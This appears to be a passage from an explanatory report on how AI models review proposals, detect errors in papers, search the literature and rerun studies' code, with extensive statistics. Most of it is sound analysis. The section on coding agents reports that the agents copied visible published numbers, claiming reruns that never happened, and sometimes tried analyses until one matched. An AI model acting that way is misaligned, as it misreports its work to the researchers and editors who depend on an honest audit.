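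Even 60 percent is only narrowly above chance on 92 pairs, and with nearly twenty models in the test, one of them could reach it by luck. Fable 5's improvement from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to reason is some evidence of real skill. The models also had biases that would matter in a referee. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 69 percent of the time.

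The human figure of 77 percent applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because a researcher had a clear preference. Before the discussions and the selection, researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, about what coin flips would give. They had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussions. The test therefore measures whether a model shares the firm preferences of a small group, and nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would lead to better research.

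Models also struggle to judge proposals for management research. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, tested eleven leading models on short research pitches from four quality tiers, and the models barely beat chance. Models given further training on journals' publication decisions showed better judgement than both the leading models and human experts. This suggests that the poor results are not a fixed limit of language models. But a model trained this way learns what journals have tended to publish, and may learn their mistakes too.

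## How many known errors models find in papers

Researchers can measure a model's recall by giving it papers with known mistakes and counting how many of those mistakes it reports. Whether a paper contains a mistake, such as treating the number 99 as a test score, is a matter of fact, while the rating a paper deserves is partly a matter of opinion. Published recall figures range from almost zero to 99 percent. Two studies that appeared less than seven weeks apart, in September and October 2026, reported 99 percent for one model and 17 percent for another.

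### Admitted errors and planted errors

Researchers can get papers with known errors by finding ones whose authors have admitted a mistake, usually in a correction or a retraction, or by planting mistakes themselves.

Admitted errors are real ones that the authors originally missed, but they aren't a fair sample of the errors that authors make, and researchers can't use all of them. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, began with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of serious errors. Many authors wrote only that the paper contained mistakes, and a model classified just 2,190 of the withdrawal notes as naming the error. Zhang and Abernethy then removed duplicates and other unsuitable cases, including errors that a reader was unlikely to find in the manuscript, such as unreliable raw data or a bug in the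 code like the one in the breakfast study. That left 1,225 papers, about three quarters of them in mathematics or physics.

Researchers who plant errors in papers can create as many as they want and know exactly which words they changed, but the edits can leave traces. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used a model to plant 1,164 contradictions in papers from AI conferences. People who read 50 of the altered passages found that 34 percent did not fit together from one sentence to the next, although only 8 percent sounded obviously AI-written. A checker might flag a passage because its sentences fit together badly and get credit for finding the contradiction.

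Whoever plants the errors decides how hard they are to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, models found the first batch of planted errors so easily that the test was useless. The final version has subtler errors, including some made by deleting a sentence that a reader would need. GPT-5.5's score of 71 out of 100 therefore depends partly on when the author stopped making the test harder. Ideally, researchers would weight each kind of error by how often it occurs in real papers, but nobody knows those frequencies.

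### Following one planted error

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to plant errors automatically in papers from a 2025 machine learning conference. To illustrate the steps with the breakfast study, suppose that its researchers had handled the missing scores correctly and had drawn lots to decide which pupils got breakfast.

GPT-5 first reads the paper and lists its main claims, one of which is that breakfast raises maths scores. It then changes the text to undermine that claim, but leaves the paper's conclusion the same. For example, it might replace the sentence about drawing lots with "We gave breakfast to the 300 pupils whose parents asked for it." Parents who ask for breakfast may also help more with homework, so the difference in scores may have nothing to do with breakfast.

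The errors then go through several filters. A fresh session of GPT-5 checks that the new text doesn't openly state the error or merely repeat a limitation already acknowledged in the paper, and another session removes errors that look too easy. GPT-5 also lists any other passages that the error affects, such as the conclusion. Finally, GPT-5 tries to find the error in the altered paper after being told that one of the claims is now broken. If it succeeds, Xi and colleagues discard the error. Only 7 percent of GPT-5's errors and 39 percent of Gemini's passed all the filters.

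The model under test gets the altered paper as a PDF and returns up to ten passages that it thinks contain errors, starting with the most serious. A program then compares each of these with the passages that GPT-5 listed. It calculates their similarity as

1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other) / (words in the longer passage).

If the model returns "the 300 pupils whose parents asked for it", the program has to add four words to get the full twelve-word sentence, so the similarity is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. A similarity above 0.5 counts as finding the error. A model also gets credit if GPT-5, acting as a judge, rates one of the model's passages as a match.

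People checked 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 valid. In a smaller sample, they agreed with 91 percent of the program's decisions to credit a model. The program credits a model for finding the right place, even if the model objects for a bad reason. That suits the use Xi and colleagues intend, which is to point human reviewers to suspicious passages.

The last filter left only errors that a model had planted and then failed to find, so recall on them will tend to be lower than on a random set of errors, especially when GPT-5 searches for errors it planted itself.

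### The first measurements

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. Of these errors, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. The most common kinds were faulty equations or proofs (37), duplicated images (27) and values that differed between the text, tables and figures (18). The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1 percent and a precision of 6.1 percent, so it made about 15 other reports for each one that matched a known error. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with a recall of 10.1 percent.

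SPOT's scoring counts every report that is not on the list of known errors as false, so a model loses precision if it finds a real error that nobody had noticed. To see how often this happened, experts went through the reports on a few withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science. They found only one such case, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. Most of the other reports were misunderstandings. For example, o3 reported that a paper recommended an acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 but used 0.2 in its experiments. The 0.2 was the concentration of the acid before mixing, while the recommended range was for the final mixture.

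Zhang and Abernethy tested o3 at about the same time and got a much higher rate, with o3 finding the admitted error in 48.2 percent of 245 withdrawn papers when allowed up to five reports per paper. The kinds of error probably explain much of the difference. On SPOT, o3 found none of the duplicated images but 34.6 percent of the errors that a reader could detect without the figures. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics or physics, and o3 did best on equations.

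Measured recall also depended on which model judged the reports. Zhang and Abernethy counted a report only if two models agreed that it matched the author's withdrawal note. o3's recall would have been 80.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge and 50.2 percent with o3 judging its own reports. Gemini's matches were sometimes guesses. For example, when a report criticised an unnumbered equation and the author had admitted an error in equation 13, Gemini rated the two "extremely likely" to be the same.

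GPT-5 found 39.1 percent of the errors planted in FLAWS, published in November 2025, when it could return ten passages per paper, and 19.2 percent when only the first three counted. None of the other four models did better. A human reviewer using GPT-5 would thus have had to read ten passages per paper to find about two fifths of the errors, which were deliberately difficult. Newer models have replaced all five, so the 2025 figures are now mainly useful as a baseline for measuring progress.

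Biswas and colleagues used a similar method, called SPECS, to test the AAAI review system. They planted 783 errors in papers from AAAI's 2025 conference, each aimed at the topic of one of the system's five stages. The table shows the results by topic.

| Kind of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
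| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The system did best on correctness and worst on significance, a weakness that respondents to the AAAI survey had also noticed. The significance stage found 53 percent of the significance errors, but the system left some of them out when it combined its findings into a review.

Biswas and colleagues designed the errors around the same five topics as the system, which may have helped it. The comparison with the single prompt is still informative because both had to find the same errors, but the system's overall recall of 64 percent may not carry over to ordinary submissions.

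### From 30 to 99 percent in economics

The highest figure comes from *Verifying the Verifiers*, by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), two economists at the University of Zurich. They wanted to check 1,000 AI-written papers in policy evaluation, which estimates the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. They began by listing the types of error in such papers that they consider critical. They call the list CRED, for "Classification of Research Errors and Defects", don't claim that it is complete, and expect to revise it regularly.

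Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used CRED to measure the share of known errors that each of 80 configurations found. About eighteen months before their report, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, found around 30 percent of the errors. The best models found about 83 percent by February 2026, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent in July 2026.

The lowest cost of reaching 50 percent recall also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year, and the lowest cost of reaching 20 percent fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months. Combinations made up largely of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were especially good value. A high price does not guarantee high recall. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the commercial service Refine.ink charged about $50 per paper and found 57 of the 100 planted errors, fewer than GPT-5.5 found for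 about $0.30 per paper.

The 99 percent figure applies to papers with a single planted error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 18 of the configurations and report that recall falls when a paper contains several errors. This matters because a careless paper probably contains more than one mistake. If a checker finds one serious error and misses two others, an editor may still have enough reason to reject the paper, but an author can't fully correct it.

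Recall also doesn't measure false reports, since a checker that flagged every sentence as an error would find every real one. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott asked an expert to assess whether reports were valid, but only for Codex 5.5, the model with the best recall when they chose it. Their precision results therefore don't show how many false reports come with the 99 percent recall.

A checker's confidence scores could help with false reports if they were well calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the reports made with 90 percent confidence were correct. People would then need to check only the doubtful ones. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too unreliable to decide which papers can skip human review. On SPOT, too, a model's confidence was only weakly related to whether it found the error.

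Even if a checker finds 99 percent of the errors in a test, a paper in which it reports no errors may be much less than 99 percent certain to be sound. Suppose that 40 of 100 papers contain one error each, and that the checker can't detect 10 of these errors, perhaps because they are of kinds outside CRED's list. It finds 99 percent of the other 30 and makes no false reports. About 70 papers then pass, and about 10 of them, or one in seven, are wrong. Raising recall from 99 to 100 percent would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining errors are of kinds that the test did not include.

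### Reviews of articles from leading journals

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, ran a test closer to ordinary peer review. Four models, two of them open-weight, reviewed 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each article. The worst model found 17.0 percent of the flaws and the best found 60.5 percent.

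The models nevertheless recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews of the original articles (75.6 percent). The rate for individual models ranged from 17.5 to 100 percent. Hamroun treats these recommendations as mistakes because the journals had already accepted the articles. That may be too strict, since some published articles deserve major revision. But the models disagreed too much about the same articles for all of them to be right. And if a model recommends at least major revision for every article, its recommendation can't help an editor tell which ones have a serious flaw.

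These results are a good reason not to treat a machine referee's silence about a paper's methods as evidence that the methods are sound. They don't show that models are worse than people at finding errors. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), human referees found about a quarter to a third of the planted errors in three trials, which is within the range of Hamroun's models. The comparison is rough, because the human referees read different papers with different errors.

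### Why 99 and 17 percent are compatible

Part of the gap comes from comparing the best of 80 configurations with the worst of four models. Hamroun's best model reached 60.5 percent, so comparing the best results gives a gap of about 39 points instead of 82. The choice of model can make an even larger difference. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two open-weight models adapted for machine learning found less than 3 percent of the errors planted in machine learning and astrophysics papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 73.3 percent in one of these two sets.

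Some errors are also much easier to find than others. When GPT-5.5 wrote ordinary reviews in the same study, it found 80 percent of one type of error and 22 percent of another. An error is relatively easy to catch if the rest of the paper contradicts it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) includes planted errors of this kind. In one, a "2.25× speed-up" in the abstract is changed to 2.5× while the results still report 2.25. A careful reader can find the mistake by comparing the two passages, without knowing the subject.

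Omissions are harder to find because there is nothing to compare. In the test with 100 planted errors, all eleven systems missed the same seven, all of which were deletions. In one paper, the test's author had removed the details of preregistration (a plan researchers file before collecting data) and the statement that the paper reported every measure. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful referee would ask about the missing information, but none of the systems did.

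Instructions also affect how many errors a model finds, because a reviewer has many things to comment on besides errors. Xi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked to look for errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems that write full reviews. It used 115 papers, each with one logical error planted by Dycke and Gurevych (2026) in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. Four of the systems, including ProReviewer itself, found between 15 and 27 percent of the errors. ProReviewer sometimes recorded the error in its notes but left it out of the review. Hamroun's models also had to write reviews, whereas CRED tests error detection, which probably explains some of the gap between their results.

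A model can even mention an error without changing its verdict. In an experiment in *PaperAnchor* (2026), five numbers in a paper's text contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the reviews' scores barely fell, so an editor who looked only at the scores would hardly notice the errors. *PaperAnchor* concludes that the reviewers saw the errors. This may overstate what they noticed, because the count includes numbers quoted in a review's summary, which a model may simply have copied.

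Finally, some errors are visible only in the code or data. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested models on changes to analysis code, with planted defects such as confusing degrees with radians. Of the 47 defects that reached the models, they caught between 31 and 46. A referee who reads only the manuscript would be unlikely to find most such defects.

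GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently the same model that reached 99 percent on CRED, caught the most defects in this test. It also rejected the most defect-free changes, 40 out of 69. If 10 of every 100 changes contained a defect, the model would reject about 62 of the 100 at these rates, and only about 10 of those would be defective. Its approvals would be much more reliable, since fewer than one in 100 of the changes it accepted would contain a defect.

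## False alarms when models search the published literature

In most tests of recall, researchers know that every paper contains an error. A model that searches published papers may read a hundred correct claims for each wrong one, so most of its reports can be false alarms even if it rarely objects to a correct claim.

### Why rare errors make most reports false

Suppose a checker scans 10,000 published claims, of which 100 (1 percent) are wrong. Its recall is 90 percent, so it flags 90 of the wrong claims. Its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, so it also flags 495 of the 9,900 correct claims. Its precision is therefore 90 / 585, or about 15 percent, and a reviewer has to dismiss more than five false alarms for each real error.

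Better recall would raise precision only slightly. The best model that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested caught 99 percent of planted errors. With that recall, the checker would find nine more wrong claims and its precision would rise to about 17 percent. For half of the reports to identify real errors, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.9 percent.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If 10 percent of the claims were wrong instead of 1 percent, the same checker would make 900 true reports and 450 false ones, a precision of 67 percent. The error rate depends partly on what counts as an error. Many papers have a typo in a formula, but presumably far fewer have a mistake that overturns their conclusions. So even if most of a checker's reports are correct when it counts every kind of mistake, most of its reports of serious mistakes can be false.

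### GPT-5 on 2,500 papers about AI

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR, a machine learning journal. They limited the search to objective mistakes, which have a clear right or wrong answer, such as an incorrect formula, a miscalculation or a number in the text that contradicts a table. They told the model not to comment on novelty, experimental design or writing quality.

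GPT-5 first listed possible mistakes in a paper. A second GPT-5 reviewer then removed those it classified as false alarms and marked some of the rest as potentially substantive. A mistake qualified if it could change some of the results, alter their interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious.

The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one mistake in 99.2 percent of the papers. The averages rose over time at all three venues.

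| Venue | Reported mistakes per paper, earliest years | Reported mistakes per paper, 2025 | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues randomly chose 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake. They divided the papers among themselves, checked all 316 reported mistakes and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2 percent. Most of the false alarms came from unusual notation or from faulty conversion of the PDF into text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and GPT-5 flagged the resulting formula as an error. In another, GPT-5 reported an error because a paper used Z for a quantity that usually has a different symbol, even though the paper had defined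 Z precisely.

The 83.2 percent precision may not hold for all 2,500 papers. Papers without a potentially substantive mistake may contain fewer real mistakes of any kind, which would lower the checker's precision on them. The people who built the checker also judged the reports, although many of the mistakes are easy for anyone to verify.

The precision is much higher than in the worked example mainly because small mistakes are common. One confirmed report, for example, was about a paper that gave 500 optimisation steps in its text and 1,000 in its table. Bianchi and colleagues judged only 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, so if only substantive mistakes count, the precision over the 316 reports falls to 27 percent.

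The checker's labels would help such a reader somewhat. It marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the human judges agreed on 62 of them. But it labelled as minor another 24 that the judges considered substantive. Bianchi and colleagues disagreed among themselves about some of the labels and advise caution about the exact numbers.

False alarms probably can't explain the whole rise at NeurIPS. If the checker had reported the same number of real mistakes per paper in 2021 and 2025, at least 2.1 of the 5.9 reports per paper in 2025, or 36 percent, would have to be false. That is about twice the measured false-alarm rate. Longer files may explain part of the rise, because NeurIPS began requiring authors to include appendices in the main PDF only in 2024. But the average still rose when Bianchi and colleagues gave the checker only the first ten pages of each paper. The trend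 could also partly reflect a change in the share of real mistakes the checker catches, since it found only 60 percent of 90 planted ones.

### The dispute over 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026 the entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced in a post that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Handmer said the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000 of them.

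Durrett (2026) objects in *In defense of astrophysics* that the audit of the 50,000 papers was shallow. It looked for signs of trouble such as retractions, leftover chatbot text and passages shared with other papers, and found very little. All 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers, made up of the 200 most cited and 459 that the project added later.

Finding 872 major errors in 659 papers is an average of 1.3 per paper, whereas finding them in 50,000 papers would be fewer than two per hundred. Either major errors are very common in these 659 papers, many of which are among the most cited in the field, or Claude counted many things that are not major errors. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in at most 36 percent of the papers from any venue, though it checked papers in a different field and defined mistakes differently.

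Durrett, a computer scientist, asked a colleague, the computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey, to look at some entries about papers Torrey knew. The first entry on the list was about a 2015 paper that simulated how the relation between a galaxy's mass and its heavy-element content changed over cosmic time. Astronomers can't measure that content directly, so they use calibrations to estimate it from a galaxy's light. Claude objected that the simulations agreed with the observations only because the paper used different calibrations for different periods.

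Torrey thinks the paper was perhaps generous in saying that its simulations matched the observations, but that it had evidence for this and made no error. Torrey also found Claude's proposed correction barely readable, and thought it relied too much on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey co-wrote one of the studies that criticise the 2015 paper's claim, and so has little obvious reason to protect the paper.

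Durrett also disputes the fourth entry, about a 2018 method for simulating exploding stars. In the simulation, an explosion pushes the surrounding gas outwards, and pushes in opposite directions should cancel so that the total momentum stays the same. Claude objected that the method boosts the push on each neighbouring parcel of gas separately, so the pushes don't cancel exactly, although the paper says they do. Someone who knows the method can test this objection by working through the equations. The first objection is harder to settle because it depends on how close the agreement must be for an author to call it a match.

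These cases are a good reason to distrust the total of 872, which so far is only a count of Claude's objections. But we can't use them to estimate what share of the reports is false, since Torrey looked at only a few entries and chose them because the papers were familiar. Specialists could estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points by judging 100 entries chosen at random.

A model that disagrees with a physics text is also not necessarily wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists re-examined answers that graders had marked wrong on six physics tests. Most of these cases involved a faulty reference answer, an unclear question or a grading mistake. Only 12 of 250 were real physics errors by a model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). After experts repaired or removed the flawed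 questions on one test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent.

Those tests used questions with definite final answers, so they are better evidence about Claude's fourth objection than about its first. A model may calculate very well and still lack information about which calibrations astronomers trust, or how closely they expect a simulation to match observations.

### What 4,158 issues in economics papers amount to

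*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes The Economist's account of a study it ran with Refine, the firm behind the Refine.ink checking service. Refine drew a random sample of 100 papers from those that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. The random sampling makes the result easier to interpret. Several AI models reviewed the papers thoroughly, and a human reviewer checked them briefly for serious errors.

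The review raised 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper. One paper in ten contained at least one grave error. Other issues were about interpretation or tables that did not match the text. If the papers with grave errors had one or two each, about one issue in 200 to 400 was grave. An editor given the full list would need a way to find the grave ones.

With a sample of 100, the true share of such papers could plausibly be from 5 to 18 percent. The human reviewer looked only for serious errors, so nobody seems to have confirmed most of the 4,158 issues. This quick review was also a weaker test than Bianchi and colleagues' study, in which people examined every report on the chosen papers. Refine sells error checking, so it benefits if readers believe that published papers contain many errors. The estimated share could also be too low, since Refine.ink missed 43 of 100 planted errors in an earlier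 test.

Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, studied papers on economic theory and found that AI made suspected flaws easier to check. But according to the account Cowen quotes, AI could not yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to locate them. This suggests a different division of labour, in which a specialist decides where to look and a model works through the details.

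The checker's findings are more reliable under this arrangement because the base rate of real flaws is higher among the passages it tests. Suppose that a specialist's suspicions are right 30 percent of the time, and that the checker from the worked example tests 100 of them. It confirms 27 of the 30 real flaws and wrongly confirms 3 or 4 of the 70 sound passages. Its precision is then almost 90 percent, compared with 15 percent when it scanned everything. However, it finds only flaws that the specialist already suspected.

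### Errors that people have confirmed

Searches of the literature do find real errors. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) reported that agents were proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and in reference databases.

Some of the clearest confirmations come from mathematics, where one counterexample can disprove a general statement. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, GPT-5 identified an unjustified step in a proof from a 2021 paper about neural networks that process graphs, which are sets of points with links between them. The theorem said that, under certain conditions, the network would always give different graphs different representations. A human judge disproved the theorem by constructing two different graphs, each with just two unconnected points, that meet the conditions but get the same representation.

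Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, confirmed all five. For some, it gave counterexamples to published theorems. Another mistake was a faulty step in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, which a co-author had noticed a few months earlier. The theorem in that paper still seems to be true.

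Five out of five is impressive, but a checker with a true precision of only about 55 percent would get the same result one time in twenty. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

A report can be correct and still miss the most important problem. The mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) described on Mastodon receiving a counterexample to a lemma, a preliminary result, in a paper they had co-written. The counterexample was correct, but the main theorem of that section did not need the lemma. The sender, whom theHigherGeometer suspected of using AI, had overlooked an incorrect description earlier in the paper of a key definition on which all the later results depended. The journal's referee had apparently missed the error too.

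### Who has to judge the reports

Producing reports costs very little. Bianchi and colleagues' checker cost less than $0.50 per paper. The Black Spatula Project and YesNoError, which also search papers for errors, spent between $0.15 and a few dollars per paper, according to an earlier Nature article quoted in lennxa's *AI Checks Papers for Errors*.

Judging the reports costs much more than producing them. At 4.66 reports per paper, the 2,500 papers in Bianchi and colleagues' study yielded about 11,650 reports for less than $1,250. If a person needed ten minutes for each report, judging all of them would take more than 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

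Ten minutes is only a guess, and the actual time depends on what a report contains. If the report shows why a lemma fails in a particular case, Castillo-Ramirez can verify the failure in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. An objection like Claude's first one in astrophysics takes longer to check because it gives no simple test. Durrett could not settle it without a specialist, and complains that the project ended up "spending human time fixing AI's errors".

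The original authors can often judge a report fastest, but they have a reason to reject it. Independent specialists have less at stake, but journals also need them as referees. Anyone who publishes a list of unchecked reports leaves the checking to the authors it names, who may have to defend correct work in public.

A second model can remove some false alarms cheaply, as in Bianchi and colleagues' system, but it may share the first model's misunderstandings. Another option is to repeat the search and keep only the errors that turn up every time. Son and colleagues found that models from early 2025 rarely rediscovered the same errors across eight runs, so this filter would have removed many real errors along with the false alarms.

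Suggested corrections also need checking. Bianchi and colleagues write that their checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8 percent of the mistakes it identifies, but this figure leaves out the mistakes for which it offered no fix. The checker proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of the fixes were correct, so it correctly fixed 65 percent of the 240.

Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals offer an AI check when authors submit a paper, and that referees examine any concrete objections in the results. Authors could then correct mistakes before publication, but referees would have more to read. Castillo-Ramirez also notes that journals rarely publish corrections to papers already in print, and proposes a public record linked to each paper, listing reported mistakes and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them.

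## Agents that rerun a study's own code and data

A person has to judge an error checker's objections, but an agent that reruns a study's code can settle some questions directly by checking whether the code produces the published number. Researchers have had little reason to do this work by hand. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) explains that everyone benefits from such checks, but the person who does them spends a long time on work that is hard to publish and can be risky for their career.

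### One rerun from start to finish

Suppose the school breakfast study comes with a replication package, a folder with its data and code. The agent unpacks it and works out what each file does and in which order to run the scripts. The main script reads the data from a folder that exists only on an author's laptop, and it needs a software library that the agent's computer lacks. The agent corrects the folder name, installs the library and runs the script.

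The agent then looks in the output for the 4.0-point difference reported in the paper. If the script prints 3.98, the two match after rounding. If it prints 3.2, the agent has to find out why. The current version of the library may handle missing values differently from the version the authors used. The authors may have updated the data after writing the paper, or mistyped the number. The agent can test the first explanation by rerunning the script with the old library, but it can't test the second without the old data.

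Running the script shows whether it works and what number it produces, but the agent has to judge which repairs are harmless, which output belongs in which table cell, and how much a difference from the published result matters. A repair can change a result, for example if the agent replaces a discontinued function with a similar one that drops incomplete records. Readers therefore need a list of the agent's changes before they can trust the rerun.

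### How reliably agents run code that works

*Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on replication packages with known correct answers. The benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. For 211 of the tasks, running the code by hand three times gave identical results each time. The other ten depend on missing data or code, so the correct answer is that the result cannot be reproduced from the package.

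The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex. Each worked through all the tasks three times. They could install software but not search the web, and in the main test they did not have the papers.

| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
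| Tasks on which the agent failed to produce an answer | 0% | 17.8% |
| Correct on the ten impossible tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Correct on the ten impossible tasks, with the paper supplied | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Codex often failed because it could not install a missing library or fix a folder name that worked only on the authors' computer. Claude Code repaired every such problem. Even when Codex produced an answer, it was right on only 75.5 percent of tasks. The two agents had slightly different instructions. Both companies have since released newer models, so the gap between the two products is probably out of date.

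Nearly all the tasks had a reproducible answer, so Claude Code's remaining wrong answers were mostly its own mistakes. In an audit, each would look like a discrepancy in the paper. If an agent gets 7 percent of results wrong and its mistakes are independent, a sound paper with ten results has about an even chance of at least one false discrepancy.

An agent could also score well by repeating published results memorised from its training data. To test for this, Alizadeh and colleagues removed identifying details from the packages and asked the agents to name each paper's title, authors, journal and year. Claude Code got all four right for 11.1 percent of the papers and Codex for none. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model might have memorised a number without being able to name the paper. Stronger evidence is that Claude Code was no less accurate on papers published after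 its training data ended, which it could hardly have memorised. It answered 96.2 percent of tasks correctly for those papers and 93.3 percent for earlier ones. Codex's accuracy was also about the same in both periods.

Giving the agents the paper as well as the package helped slightly overall, and raised Claude Code's accuracy from 93.4 to 94.5 percent. But on the ten impossible tasks, Claude Code was always right without the paper and wrong in 11 of 30 attempts with it. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that agents tend to copy the published number when they can see it, and so report a successful rerun that never took place. Kohler and colleagues blanked out the results in their own system to avoid the same problem. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that subtle changes to the instructions could lead agents to try different analyses until one matched the published result. It seems safer to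 hide the published numbers from the agent that runs the code and compare them with its output afterwards.

### Discrepancies in 3,460 economics articles

Economics is a good field for large-scale reruns because its leading journals have long required authors to publish replication packages. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) collected all the available packages for articles published since 2000 in five top general economics journals. The study covers 4,452 articles, while many earlier studies of this kind covered dozens or hundreds. A language model reran the original calculations, compared the results with the published ones, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their online appendices (78 percent).

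This is a count of articles with at least one discrepancy, and economics articles contain many numbers. If each article and its appendix report 300 numbers, and each number has an independent 0.5 percent chance of not matching, about 78 percent of articles will have at least one mismatch. The same figure could therefore come from a literature in which 99.5 percent of the numbers match, or from a much worse one, depending on how many discrepancies the flagged articles have and whether those affect the conclusions. Some of the flags may also be the model's mistakes.

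Schwartz and colleagues present the figures as provisional. They are still improving the workflow and had processed less of the material in the appendices than in the articles. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models, but the company does not endorse the results.

The workflow also tests how much a result depends on a small part of the data by removing one unit, such as a person or a country, and recalculating the estimate. Earlier researchers had proposed this kind of test and tried it on nine articles. Schwartz and colleagues applied it to 1,908 articles, and in 963 of them, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent.

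The percentage change depends on the size of the original estimate. Suppose one pupil in the breakfast group scored 30 points above the group's average. Removing that pupil lowers the 300-pupil group's average by 30 / 299, or about 0.1 points. A 4-point difference between the groups would shrink by only 2.5 percent. But if the study also reported a difference of 0.05 points on a secondary measure, a shift of 0.1 would change it by 200 percent and reverse its sign, although nobody would have based a conclusion on so small a difference. An article counts among the 963 if this happens to any estimate tested. The result is most worrying when the main estimate changes.

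In 496 articles, the workflow also made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy, sometimes by replacing an approximation with an exact solution. A plain rerun would have repeated the approximation and any error in it, so its results would have matched the article's.

### The audit of ICML's top papers

In July 2026 a company called SAI published an audit of all 168 papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had selected for talks that year. These were the top 0.7 percent of 23,918 submissions. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, SAI was co-founded by University of Chicago professor Chenhao Tan and used its own product, SAI Review, for the audit. The product reads a paper, downloads its code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the results with each of the paper's claims. SAI therefore has a commercial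 interest in finding that ordinary peer review misses a lot.

Only 104 of the papers had public code, and SAI completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80 percent in only eight. 机器之心 presents these as counts out of 105, while *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the total as the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The share of papers above 80 percent is about 8 percent with the first total and 9 percent with the second.

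The audit's report also says that 58 of the 92 papers can't be reproduced, but this means that SAI reproduced at most 40 percent of their claims, so some of their results may have come out as published. SAI's median score was 28 to 30 percent, depending on how many checkable claims a paper needed to be included. The median rose to between 42 and 50 percent when SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware. A good part of the apparent failure therefore comes from the limits of the audit. But even among experiments that ran, SAI did not reproduce about half of the claims in a typical paper.

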